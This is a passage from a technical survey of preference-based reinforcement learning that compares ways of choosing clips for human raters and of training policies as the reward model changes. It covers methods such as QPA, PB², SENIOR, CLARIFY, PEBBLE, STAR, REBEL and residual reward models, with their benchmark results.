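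In a second experiment, experts watched videos of races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid. The researchers used the resulting 118 comparisons to learn weights for overtaking and collisions. Agents trained for aggressive driving left the track 7.9 times on average with Soft-TAC and 3.9 times with cross-entropy, a significant difference. The Soft-TAC agents also had more collisions, 24.1 against 19.0, but that difference was not significant, and the two groups attempted to overtake about as often.

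Agents trained for timid driving had fewer collisions and overtaking attempts with Soft-TAC than with cross-entropy, though neither difference was quite significant. The learned rewards disagreed with the experts on most pairs, with a TAC of about −0.27 for Soft-TAC (about 37% accuracy) and −0.32 for cross-entropy (about 34%). Possibly the rewards couldn't match the experts' ranking because the researchers fixed the reward for progress and limited the learned weights to a set range. The agents still drove timidly because a heavy collision penalty and no reward for overtaking were enough to keep them away from other cars.

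## Choosing which behaviour raters judge

Training can correct an error in the reward model only if some label reveals it. Raters judge less than 1% of what the agent does, so the choice of clips to show them partly determines where the model will reliably agree with them.

### Scoring candidate pairs

Suppose the walker's training reaches a feedback session that allows 10 queries. The software cuts random segments from stored trajectories and pairs them up, making perhaps 100 candidate pairs. It scores each pair and sends the 10 highest-scoring pairs to the rater. Methods differ mainly in how they score pairs and which trajectories they take segments from.

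Uniform sampling sends the rater 10 random pairs of clips without scoring them. Ensemble-disagreement sampling scores each pair by the variance of the reward networks' predicted probabilities that the rater will prefer the first clip. If three networks predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.096. If they predict 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.002. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) counts votes instead. If a share $p$ of the networks predicts that the rater will prefer the first clip, the score is $p(1-p)$. With three networks, the score is 0 if they all predict the same preference and 2/9 otherwise, so it can't rank the pairs on which they split.

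Entropy sampling needs only one network and picks the pairs to which it gives a probability near 0.5. If three networks all give 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum but the disagreement is zero. All three predict that the clips are about equally good, and a rater's choice between them might be close to random. Information gain, another score in the same paper, accounts for this by taking the entropy of the average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions. This gives 0.31 bits for predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and zero for three predictions of 0.5.

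The highest-scoring pairs may also be near copies of one another, such as 10 views of the same fall. B-Pref, by Lee and colleagues, describes coverage sampling, which spreads the queries out by picking pairs one at a time so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen pair. Coverage sampling can follow a first selection by disagreement or entropy.

### Why uncertain pairs often add little

Disagreement sampling has a mixed record. Random choice beat it on some tasks in the 2017 experiments, and Hu, Li and colleagues note in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that later studies often found only marginal gains. *LEMUR* reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times larger than needed, but uniform sampling also achieved most of the possible return. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with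 Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), however, uses disagreement sampling throughout because it reliably produced the best policies among B-Pref's sampling rules.

Clips selected by ensemble disagreement may be too similar for raters to compare. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a rater who skips a pair when the two clips have close total rewards on the benchmark. On four tasks, this rater answered 13% to 32% of the queries from OPRL, which selects by ensemble disagreement, but 36% to 50% of those from a plain baseline. A likely reason is that clips of nearly equal value give the ensemble's networks no consistent difference to learn, so their predictions depend more on their random starting weights. An error-free script can still label such pairs correctly, but a person may have to skip or guess.

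Disagreement within the ensemble may also be a poor guide to what the labels leave uncertain. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, trained several policies at once, each on the rewards from a different network in the ensemble. The policies should have behaved differently if the networks disagreed about anything important, but the group performed much like a single policy with a single reward network.

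Hu and colleagues offer a third explanation, which they call query-policy misalignment. Once the walker can walk, its buffer still contains many early falls, and the networks may disagree about which fall was worse. A rater's label would improve the reward model's ranking of falls but do little for the policy, which no longer falls.

### Query-policy alignment

To demonstrate the problem, Hu and colleagues used a point that moves across a flat square towards a goal in one corner. A simulated rater compared five-step clips by their distance from the goal, and each run was limited to eight labels, one per session. They trained the point with PEBBLE, choosing clips by uniform sampling, disagreement sampling or random choice from recent trajectories. They then plotted the clips each method selected in the early sessions.

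Uniform and disagreement sampling mostly selected clips outside the area the current policy visited. Clips from recent trajectories matched that area much better, and the policy learned faster with them. The reward model trained on recent clips penalised detours more strictly, which was what the policy needed at that point, even though the model did not closely match the benchmark reward.

The same pattern appeared on walker-walk, walker-run and cheetah-run. The actions in the clips PEBBLE usually queried had low probability under the current policy. Changing only the rule for selecting clips raised this probability substantially and also raised return.

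**Recent queries.** QPA (Query-Policy Alignment), the method built on this finding, uses one reward network and no uncertainty score. It picks random pairs of clips from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10, whereas PEBBLE's query buffer held 100. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite last 1,000 steps, so with 10 trajectories, raters judge behaviour from the last 10,000 steps. An alternative is to generate new clips with the current policy, but that would use extra simulator steps.

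**Hybrid replay.** QPA also changes which experience trains the critic. It draws half of each batch from the whole replay buffer, as is usual in SAC, and half from the recent trajectories, so the critic trains more on the states where the reward model has fresh labels. If the buffer holds 500 trajectories, a transition from the last 10 is 51 times as likely to be sampled as an older one. QPA returns to ordinary sampling once the label budget runs out.

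QPA also gets more training data from each label by cutting 20 shorter pairs, of 35 to 45 steps, from every labelled pair of 50-step clips and giving each the original pair's label. This assumes that the clip that was better over 50 steps is also better in every shorter pair, which isn't always true.

### The error bound

An appendix gives a simple argument for concentrating on the current policy. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits. Suppose that, averaged over $d^\pi$, the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $\epsilon$, and the critic's estimate differs from the exact value under the learned reward by at most $\alpha$. Then

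$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left|Q^{\pi}_{r}-\hat Q^{\pi}_{\hat r}\right|\leq\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{r}$ is the policy's value under the true reward and $\hat Q^{\pi}_{\hat r}$ is the critic's estimate. The proof splits the total error into an error in the reward and an error in the critic. A reward error of $\epsilon$ recurs at every step, and its discounted sum is $\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon+\gamma^2\epsilon+\dots=\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can therefore add up to 1. Recent queries aim to reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid replay aims to reduce $\alpha$.

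Neither term depends on states that the policy doesn't visit, which is the argument for collecting labels on the states it does visit. But the bound applies only to how accurately the critic values the current policy. To improve, the policy has to try actions it seldom takes now, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is accurate for those actions. The proof also assumes that the policy's next states have the same distribution as its current ones, which is true of a steady gait but not of an arm that reaches for a drawer once. Finally, $\epsilon$ measures differences in reward values, which comparisons don't fully determine. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuitive explanation, and it is best read that way.

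### Benchmark results for QPA

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, which adds data augmentation and machine-made labels to PEBBLE. Both PEBBLE and SURF selected queries by disagreement. An error-free script gave labels during policy training, and each method ran five times per task. The table shows final return on the first six tasks and success rates on the last three, which come from Meta-World.

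| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
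| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three on every task, but results vary a lot between runs. On quadruped-walk, the standard deviation is about 300 for both QPA and PEBBLE, so a gap of 179 between averages of five runs could easily be chance. The small gaps between QPA and PEBBLE on Meta-World could easily be chance too. The gains over PEBBLE are clearest on the two walker tasks. Choosing better clips could not make up for too few labels on humanoid-stand, where halving the budget to 5,000 cut QPA's return from 467 to 79.

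The researchers added QPA's components to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries helped on their own, but the full gain also required hybrid replay. Creating extra pairs by cropping labelled clips usually helped. Drawing 50% or 80% of the batch from recent trajectories worked about equally well, and drawing none worked worse.

In a small test, two human raters gave 100 labels on cheetah-run, and QPA again learned more from the labels than PEBBLE did. Both raters were researchers on the study, and they could skip pairs that were hard to judge.

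Other researchers have had less success with QPA. In *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), QPA and PEBBLE both had an average success rate of 53% on six Meta-World tasks. In Kharyal and colleagues' tests of R4, QPA did far better than PEBBLE on walker-walk but worse on both quadruped tasks. On Driss and colleagues' navigation task, which is much like the one in the original demonstration, QPA scored below PEBBLE with four, six and eight labels. So querying recent behaviour often helps, but how much depends on the task and the set-up.

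### What recent clips leave out

Asking raters to judge recent behaviour improves the reward model's agreement with them on what the policy does now, but can leave the model wrong about other behaviour. Suppose the walker has learned to shuffle forward on its knees. More recent clips will help the reward model distinguish good shuffles from bad ones, but they won't show raters any upright walking. The predicted reward for upright walking therefore remains a guess, and if that guess is low, training will do little to move the policy towards it.

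Hu and colleagues tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Return fell on the locomotion tasks. Their explanation is that a random draw from the buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by luck, so the labels are mostly wasted.

That result shows that old behaviour is a poor use of labels, but the experiment doesn't test whether raters should see new behaviour, because the replay buffer contains only what earlier policies did. If the walker has never walked upright, the buffer has no clip of it doing so. In QPA, new behaviour has to come from the policy's own randomness, and removing SAC's entropy bonus made QPA perform worse.

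The recent buffer can be too large or too small. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. On quadruped-run, a buffer of 50 gave no improvement, probably because the older trajectories no longer resembled the current policy's behaviour. A buffer of 5 was not always better than one of 10, which the researchers attribute to clips so alike that comparing them gave little information.

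### Training several policies for variety

PB² widens the choice by training three policies on one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, only maximises the predicted reward, as in QPA. The other two also earn a bonus for being distinguishable. A classifier $q$ looks at a state and estimates which policy reached it, and policy $i$ maximises

$$\hat r(s,a)+\lambda\log q(i\mid s).$$

If all three policies visit a state equally often, $q$ is 1/3 and the logarithm is −1.10. If only policy $i$ visits the state, the logarithm is close to 0, so each policy gains by visiting states that the others don't. A policy gets the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which keeps it from being different but useless. After every feedback session, the other two policies restart as copies of the anchor, and the bonus stops for about 5,000 steps so that all three can adapt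 to the new rewards. Raters then compare recent clips from different policies.

In a maze example from Driss and colleagues, the reward models of QPA and PB² both favoured a dead end in the upper left after the same first four labels. QPA was still stuck there after 20 labels. One of PB²'s three policies found the right corridor by the twelfth label. PB²'s reward model then learned from comparisons between that route and the others, and all three policies were following the new route by the sixteenth label.

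Average results over five runs support the idea less consistently. On the open navigation task, where scores closer to zero are better, PB² scored −211 with four labels, compared with −406 for QPA. With 10 labels, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 compared with −127 for PB². In the maze, PB² had the lowest average of all the methods with eight labels, but with 20 labels it had the highest, at 146 compared with 111 for QPA.

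PB² had its clearest advantage with an unreliable rater. The script answered at random whenever two clips' returns differed by less than a set percentage of the larger one. At 10%, for example, it would choose randomly between returns of 40 and 43. Driss and colleagues ran four Control Suite tasks ten times each, with 100 labels for cheetah-run and walker-walk, 250 for walker-run and 1,000 for quadruped-walk. PB² and QPA did about equally well with no random answers, but at the 10% threshold PB² reached a return of about 750 on walker-walk, compared with about 400 for QPA and about 350 for PEBBLE.

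This fits the way QPA works. Once a policy has settled down, its recent clips look alike, so a rater who guesses on close pairs guesses often. Clips from policies that have learned to behave differently differ more. This approach requires training three policies instead of one, and with 10 queries per session, four or five worked no better than three. All the labels came from scripts rather than human raters.

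### Looking for clear differences in movement

SENIOR selects clips by how the robot's hand moves. Ni and colleagues designed it for robot arms, where a clip the reward model is uncertain about may show the arm hardly moving. SENIOR first draws random pairs of clips from the replay buffer and estimates how densely the hand's positions are packed together in each clip. This density is lower when the hand travels more. SENIOR then keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement and, from these, picks pairs in which the hands moved in the most different directions.

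It measures direction with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the positions vary most but not which way the hand moved along it. Unless the software determines that separately, two clips of the same movement could count as opposites.

SENIOR also gives the agent an exploration bonus for hand positions that are common in the labelled clips but rare in the agent's experience. The bonus is meant to produce more task-related clips for raters to judge, and it fades during training.

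SENIOR collects labels at intervals during policy training, although Driss and colleagues describe it as an offline method. Ni and colleagues tested it on six Meta-World tasks with labels from an error-free script, using 1,000 labels each for opening and unlocking a door and 250 for each of the other four tasks. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate after a million steps from 53% to 86%. Adding it to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic predicts the labels, raised the rate from 54% to 97%. On door-lock, SENIOR with MRN succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

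Selection accounts for only part of this gain. SENIOR's two halves, selection and an exploration bonus, each improved on MRN when used alone. Selection contributed most on door-lock, and the bonus contributed most on handle-press. The researchers also tuned the bonus and reported the best settings.

The experiments don't test the main argument for SENIOR, that people find its pairs easier to judge. A script that never errs supplied the labels, so easier pairs could not make them more accurate, and the gain must come from what the clips contain. The argument has indirect support, since success fell sharply when the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong. They also retrained the best policies in a modified simulator and ran them on a physical arm, again without labels from people. SENIOR with MRN opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, against 55% for the next best method.

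### Learning which pairs raters can judge

CLARIFY learns from the pairs of clips that raters skip as well as the pairs they judge. A neural network maps each clip to a point. Training moves two points apart if a rater could choose between the clips, and together if the rater could not. A further loss groups preferred clips together and rejected clips together. The distance between two new clips then indicates how likely a rater is to see a difference. The software favours pairs at distances where raters have usually given clear answers, and selects the remaining queries by ensemble disagreement.

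The tests are offline, with both the clips and the policy's training data drawn from a fixed set. They cover seven Meta-World tasks and two from the Control Suite. The simulated rater skipped a pair if the two clips' total rewards differed by less than half the average total for a clip of that length. On the Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 58% for CLARIFY and 46% for OPRL. The simulated rater also answered far more of CLARIFY's queries, between 47% and 76% on the four tasks that Mu and colleagues checked. On dial-turn, CLARIFY succeeded 60% of the time with 100 labels and about 77% with 500, and barely improved with more.

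Human raters gave 100 labels per run on walker-walk, with three runs for each method. Policies reached a return of 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. The raters could choose a preferred behaviour in 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's, and their choices matched the benchmark reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL. Three runs are few, but the difference in accuracy suggests that some apparent rater error comes from asking about pairs that are too close.

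Choosing pairs for clarity alone works badly, however. When Mu and colleagues always took the pairs most likely to be clear, success on dial-turn fell from 78% to 61%, and on sweep-into from 68% to 49%. They suspect that the queries had become too similar to one another. The reward model also tends to order obvious pairs correctly already, so raters' answers correct little. In an online run, the network also has to judge clips from a policy unlike those it learned from, and the offline tests don't show how well it would do so.

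### When a person decides when to step in

A person can watch a physical robot continuously and choose the moments that need correction, so the software doesn't have to select queries. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a Franka robot arm. During training, a person could take over with a hand-held controller. Each time they did, the software recorded the person's action as preferred and the action the policy had been about to take as rejected. Each comparison covers a single step in a single state, so no one has to work out which part of a 50-step clip the person objected to.

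OHP-RL doesn't fit a reward model to these comparisons. A separately trained image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and the comparisons change the policy directly. In states where a person stepped in, training moves the policy's action towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. A learned weight between 0 and 1 controls how strongly. Its target is

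$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A(s)}},\qquad A(s)=Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a),$$

where $a_p$ is the person's action, $\tilde a$ is what the policy would do now, and $Q$ is the critic. If the person's action is better by 2, the target is 0.88, and if the policy's own action has become better by 2, it is 0.12. In states from ordinary operation, training pushes the weight towards zero, so a correction at one point doesn't spread to places where nobody objected.

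The tasks were pressing a bell from above, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. Without human help, the final policies succeeded 100%, 70% and 68% of the time. Policies trained with SIL-RI, which partly imitates corrections, succeeded 100%, 46% and 66% of the time. The person also had to step in less often as training went on. Mo and colleagues do not report a number of corrections that can be compared with a label budget. The software also started with some successful demonstrations.

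In one variation on the method, learning from corrections without the success reward worked only 34% of the time on the bell task. In another, on the sandbag task, the person moved the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal, so the corrections showed what to avoid but not how to succeed. OHP-RL's success rate fell to 52% and SIL-RI's to 30%. Treating a correction as a comparison therefore seems to tolerate rough guidance better than copying it does. But no reward model learns from the person, so the results don't show whether corrections would reduce model-rater disagreement.

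### Recent, uncertain or varied

Showing raters recent clips is a sensible starting point for an off-policy learner with a large buffer of old behaviour, as long as the policy is still improving. The change takes almost no work, because the software only has to keep fewer trajectories in its query buffer. On-policy methods usually don't need this change, since their clips already come from the current policy.

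Uncertainty makes most sense as a second step, for choosing among recent pairs that the rater can tell apart. Selecting by uncertainty also needs a check against sending near-identical queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) offers theoretical support for choosing a whole batch together. Its method uses optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for picking the most informative set of measurements, and has performance guarantees. An ensemble is hard to justify for selection alone when scoring takes a lot of compute, and adjusting the length of clips may matter more, as it did in *LEMUR*.

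Varied clips are worth the extra training when the policy has stopped improving but raters still dislike what it does, when there are several distinct ways to do the task, or when people rather than scripts give the labels. The share of "can't tell" answers is easy to track, and if it rises during a run, the recent clips have probably become too alike, and more labels from the same policy will add little.

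## Training the policy while the reward model changes

Every refit of the reward model leaves the rewards in the replay buffer out of date. If the walker has taken 500,000 steps, as many as 500,000 stored transitions can have the wrong reward.

The refitted reward model may also overfit to its few hundred labels and score new clips incorrectly. Training the policy makes these errors matter more because it favours the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which the model often scores too highly.

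### How PEBBLE works

Many later methods build on PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues designed so that SAC could learn from changing rewards. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms, which needed far more simulator steps.

PEBBLE begins with unsupervised pre-training, a period of exploration without labels. The aim is to give raters more to compare than an untrained walker's falls. During pre-training, the policy earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

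$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ in the replay buffer. If that neighbour is at a distance of 2, the bonus is 0.69, and if it is at a distance of 0.1, the bonus is −2.30. PEBBLE also divides the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. The walker learns to move in many ways, so the first queries show clearly different behaviour. PEBBLE then keeps the policy and the buffer but starts a new critic, because the old one had learned to predict exploration bonuses.

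From then on, PEBBLE repeats four steps:

1. It selects pairs of clips and asks the rater to compare them.
2. It refits the reward model to all the labels so far, using the cross-entropy loss.
3. It relabels the whole replay buffer, replacing the reward in every transition with the new model's prediction.
4. It trains the policy with SAC until the next session, and stores each new transition with the current model's reward.

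In the last step, the critic's loss on a transition is

$$\left(Q(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\bar V(s_{t+1})\right)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the critic's estimate for the next state, including the entropy bonus.

The change from exploration bonuses to learned rewards is abrupt. RIME, a later method for noisy labels, uses a warm start to make this change less abrupt, fitting the reward model to the exploration bonuses before the first labels arrive.

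### One transition before and after a refit

Suppose the walker has learned to hop, and the reward model gives each step of the hop a reward of 0.6. Ignoring the entropy bonus, hopping forever has a discounted return of $0.6/(1-0.99)=60$, and the critic has learned this value. Raters then prefer walking to hopping in several comparisons, and the refitted reward model gives those same steps a reward of −0.2 each.

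Without relabelling, if 90 of 100 similar transitions in the buffer carried the old reward of 0.6 and 10 carried the new reward of −0.2, the critic would learn from an average reward of 0.52 and still favour the hop. Relabelling sets all 100 rewards to −0.2.

After relabelling, the critic still has to adjust its estimates to the new rewards. Its target for the transition falls only from $0.6+0.99\times60=60$ to $-0.2+0.99\times60=59.2$, because the estimate for the next state still comes from the old rewards. The correct value of hopping forever is now −20. Even if every pass through the buffer moved each estimate exactly to its target, the critic would need 69 passes to cover half the distance to that value. A neural network may adjust faster, because changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. QPA's hybrid replay helps by training the critic more often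 on recently visited states.

Lee and colleagues report that relabelling let the agent reuse all its experience and learn with far fewer simulator steps and labels. Relabelling doesn't change the reward model, so it cannot reduce the model's disagreement with raters. It also copies any new mistake in the model to every transition in the buffer.

### SURF

Park, Seo and colleagues introduced SURF in 2022 to give the reward model more training data without more work for the rater. SURF cuts shorter pairs of segments from each labelled pair and gives them the original label, as QPA does. It also uses the reward model to predict which segment a rater would prefer in unlabelled pairs, and keeps the confident predictions as pseudo-labels.

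Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the rater wants. If the reward model wrongly gives a probability of 0.995 that hopping is better than walking, its pseudo-labels repeat the mistake. The gradient from a pseudo-label that favours hopping has a size of 0.005, while the gradient from a rater's label that favours walking has a size of 0.995. About 200 pseudo-labels on similar pairs would therefore cancel one correct label, and software can produce any number of pseudo-labels.

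SURF changes how the reward model fits the data, so it can raise or lower agreement with raters. The evidence that it improves return is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, SURF beat PEBBLE on both walker tasks but on none of the three Meta-World tasks.

### Meta-Reward-Net

An ordinary refit of the reward model checks only whether the predicted rewards reproduce the rater's choices. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which Liu, Bai and colleagues published in 2022, also checks whether a critic trained on the predicted rewards would reproduce those choices.

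MRN works at two levels. At the inner level, the critic trains on the current predicted rewards. At the outer level, MRN uses the critic's estimates to predict the rater's choices, and adjusts the reward model to make those predictions more accurate. This requires working out how a change in a reward would have changed the critic. In a simple case, the critic moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its target at each update:

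$$Q\leftarrow Q+\eta\left(\hat r+\gamma\bar V-Q\right).$$

Raising the reward by 1 then raises the critic's new estimate by $\eta$, which is 0.1 if $\eta=0.1$. If the critic's estimate for a preferred clip is too low, MRN can trace the error back to the reward and raise the reward.

The extra signal helps produce rewards that a critic can learn from, but it doesn't measure exactly what the rater judged, because a critic's estimate includes rewards after the clip ends. If the walker looks steady throughout a 50-step clip and falls on the next step, the rater sees a good clip, while an accurate critic gives the clip's final steps a low value. Adjusting the reward model to remove this difference could make its rewards less accurate.

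### STAR

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addressed the reward model and the critic separately. It limited how confident the reward model could become and kept the policy closer to actions the agent had already tried.

**A margin for the reward model.** STAR softens the labels, which stops the cross-entropy loss from widening the gap between correctly ordered clips without limit. If $y$ is 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, the new label is

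$$y_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)y+\varepsilon(1-y).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the value in the experiments, the labels become 0.95 and 0.05. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted totals differ by

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=\log 19=2.94.$$

If the gap is already 5, training makes it smaller.

If the reward model scores the rejected clip 5 units above the preferred one, STAR's gradient is 0.94, compared with 0.11 with the 2017 allowance for random answers. STAR's larger gradient lets new labels correct confident mistakes, but it also means the loss gives little protection against a wrong label.

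The margin doesn't require the model to change the order of any labelled pair, so any improvement in agreement has to come from better predictions on new clips. The target gap is also the same for every pair. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the target is 2.94 for all three pairs, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the model can't match all three targets.

Critics tend to overestimate the value of actions because the policy selects the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose three actions are each worth 10, but the critic estimates them at 9, 10 and 12. The policy selects the third, and the estimate of 12 then becomes part of the target for the previous state.

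STAR trains a second critic whose targets use only actions recorded in the replay buffer. It uses this critic to build a reference policy that gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. STAR then penalizes the main policy for moving away from this reference.

Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, this second estimate never exceeds the ordinary one, because it chooses from fewer actions. The two are equal if the data include every state and action. The theorem compares critics trained on the same rewards, so the second estimate can still be too high if the reward model overrates behaviour already in the buffer.

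### STAR's results

Bai and colleagues tested STAR on six tasks. A script labelled clips without error during policy training. The label budgets were 100 for cheetah-run, button-press and window-open, 200 for walker-walk, 1,000 for quadruped-walk and 4,000 for sweep-into. Each method ran five times per task. The table shows average scores as a share of SAC's score on the benchmark reward.

| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
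|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the Control Suite | 0.704 | 0.550 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| Three from Meta-World | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

STAR's average over all six tasks was 35% higher than MRN's. MRN did much better than PEBBLE on Meta-World in these tests, but the two performed about the same when Ni and colleagues tested them on other Meta-World tasks.

The Meta-World score of 1.000 is hard to interpret because, in a separate experiment, STAR succeeded 65% of the time on window-open and 81% on sweep-into. Either SAC also fell well short of full success, or the two sets of results come from different points in training.

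That experiment switched off the margin, the policy penalty or both:

| Task | Neither | Margin only | Policy penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run, return | 492 | 580 | 609 | 714 |
| Window-open, success | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweep-into, success | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

On all three tasks, the policy penalty alone helped more than the margin alone. Much of STAR's gain therefore seems to come from changing how the policy uses the reward.

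To check the reward model, the researchers plotted its normalised predictions alongside the benchmark reward over time on cheetah-run and window-open. With the margin, the predictions varied less and followed the benchmark reward more closely. This suggests that the margin improves the reward model, but the plots use behaviour from a policy trained with STAR, and they don't show how much the margin improved pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs a model orders correctly.

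They also measured overestimation on cheetah-run by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the policy's actual discounted return under the benchmark reward. The estimate was 32% too high with SURF, 25% with MRN and 7% with STAR. These figures combine errors in the critic with errors and differences of scale in the reward model, because the critic learned from predicted rewards while the actual return used benchmark rewards. For example, a perfect critic would appear to overestimate by 10% if every predicted reward were 10% too high.

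Softening with $\varepsilon$ as small as 0.01 helped, but large values made the results worse. Tasks with fewer labels did best with more softening, as one would expect if softening mainly prevents memorisation.

STAR also did well with offline human labels, but its advantage was smaller. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 labels per task from an existing set. STAR's average was 5% higher than that of DTR, another offline method, on four maze tasks and 3% higher on four locomotion tasks. On four robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, behind the 79.3 of a method called IPL.

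### REBEL

In REBEL, fitting the reward model depends partly on what the policy is doing. Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, call the extra term "agent preference". The reward model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\hat P(\text{rater's choice})\right]+\lambda V_{\hat r}(\pi_k),$$

where $V_{\hat r}(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected discounted return under the predicted reward, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The idea is to stop the new reward from differing too much from the one that produced the current policy.

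The term can also increase without improving the reward model. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves all comparisons of equal-length clips unchanged, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it adds nearly $100c$ to the value of a 1,000-step episode. Limiting the size of the rewards would stop this growth. If the model instead raises rewards only for the policy's current behaviour, it discourages the policy from changing, which is a problem when raters dislike that behaviour.

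A script that imitated some human mistakes labelled the behaviour of the Control Suite's walker during training. REBEL reached a return of about 900 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 for PEBBLE, and SURF came in between. $\lambda$ needed careful tuning. The paper gives no label budget for the comparison and doesn't specify whether the walker had to stand, walk or run, so these returns are hard to compare with those of other methods.

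A later version of the paper, *REBEL* by Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), derives the term from theory and arrives at the opposite sign. It starts from the observation that changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the behaviour that raters will judge. Fitting the reward model should take this into account, but doing so exactly requires second derivatives of very large networks. The researchers instead treat the policy $\pi$ as a separate variable and add a penalty term for failing to maximise the predicted reward:

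$$\lambda\left(V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\right),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that reward. They then assume that rewards are never negative and drop $V_{\hat r}(\pi)$, which leaves $-\lambda V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)$.

That last step changes what the term does. If the current policy is already the best one and has a value of 50, the full penalty is zero, but the simplified one is $-50\lambda$. The simplified penalty therefore favours lower predicted rewards for the best policy, even though there is no gap left to close. This could counteract overestimation, but the original version raised the rewards of current behaviour, so the derivation can't explain why the original experiment worked. The later version reports better efficiency than PEBBLE and SURF on several Control Suite tasks.

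Both versions change the reward model, so they can affect its agreement with raters. But neither directly optimizes that agreement, because the added term contains no labels and competes with the part of the objective that contains them.

### Adding a learned correction to an existing reward

A designer can often write a rough reward even when a complete one is out of reach. For a robot arm, the negative distance between the hand and an object encourages the arm to reach for it, though not necessarily to do the right thing with it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a prior reward $r^0$ fixed and add a learned correction:

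$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\left(s,a,r^0(s,a)\right).$$

A residual reward model adds a learned correction, or residual, to a prior reward. It trains on comparisons with the ordinary loss, applied to this sum. The correction takes the prior reward as an input and is the average of three networks, whose tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1.

Labels therefore affect the residual most where the prior is wrong. Suppose the residual is still zero and the prior's totals for two clips differ by 3. The gradient's magnitude is 0.05 if the rater agrees with the prior and 0.95 if the rater disagrees. Because the prior is fixed, part of every stored reward also stays the same after a refit.

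Another way to use a prior is to train a network to reproduce it and then fine-tune that network on comparisons. On the button-press task, with a reward learned from demonstrations as the prior, this method reached a success rate of only 20%, while adding a residual to the same reward reached 100%. Cao and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network's gradient fell almost to zero when it switched from the demonstration loss to the comparison loss, and the network stopped learning.

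### Results for residual reward models

Cao and colleagues built their method on PEBBLE without its pre-training. They tried three kinds of prior: simple hand-written formulas, reward functions written by the language model GPT-5, and rewards learned from demonstrations. A script labelled clips during policy training, and each method ran ten times per task. The label budgets were 5,000 for button-press, door-open and door-unlock, 10,000 for sweep-into, 1,000 for quadruped-walk and 500 for walker-walk.

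All three kinds of prior did better than PEBBLE overall. GPT-5's rewards worked best on the Meta-World tasks, and the handwritten ones also did well there. When SAC trained on a prior alone, it succeeded at most 60% of the time on door-unlock and button-press. Adding the residual raised this to 100%, even when the prior measured only the distance from hand to object.

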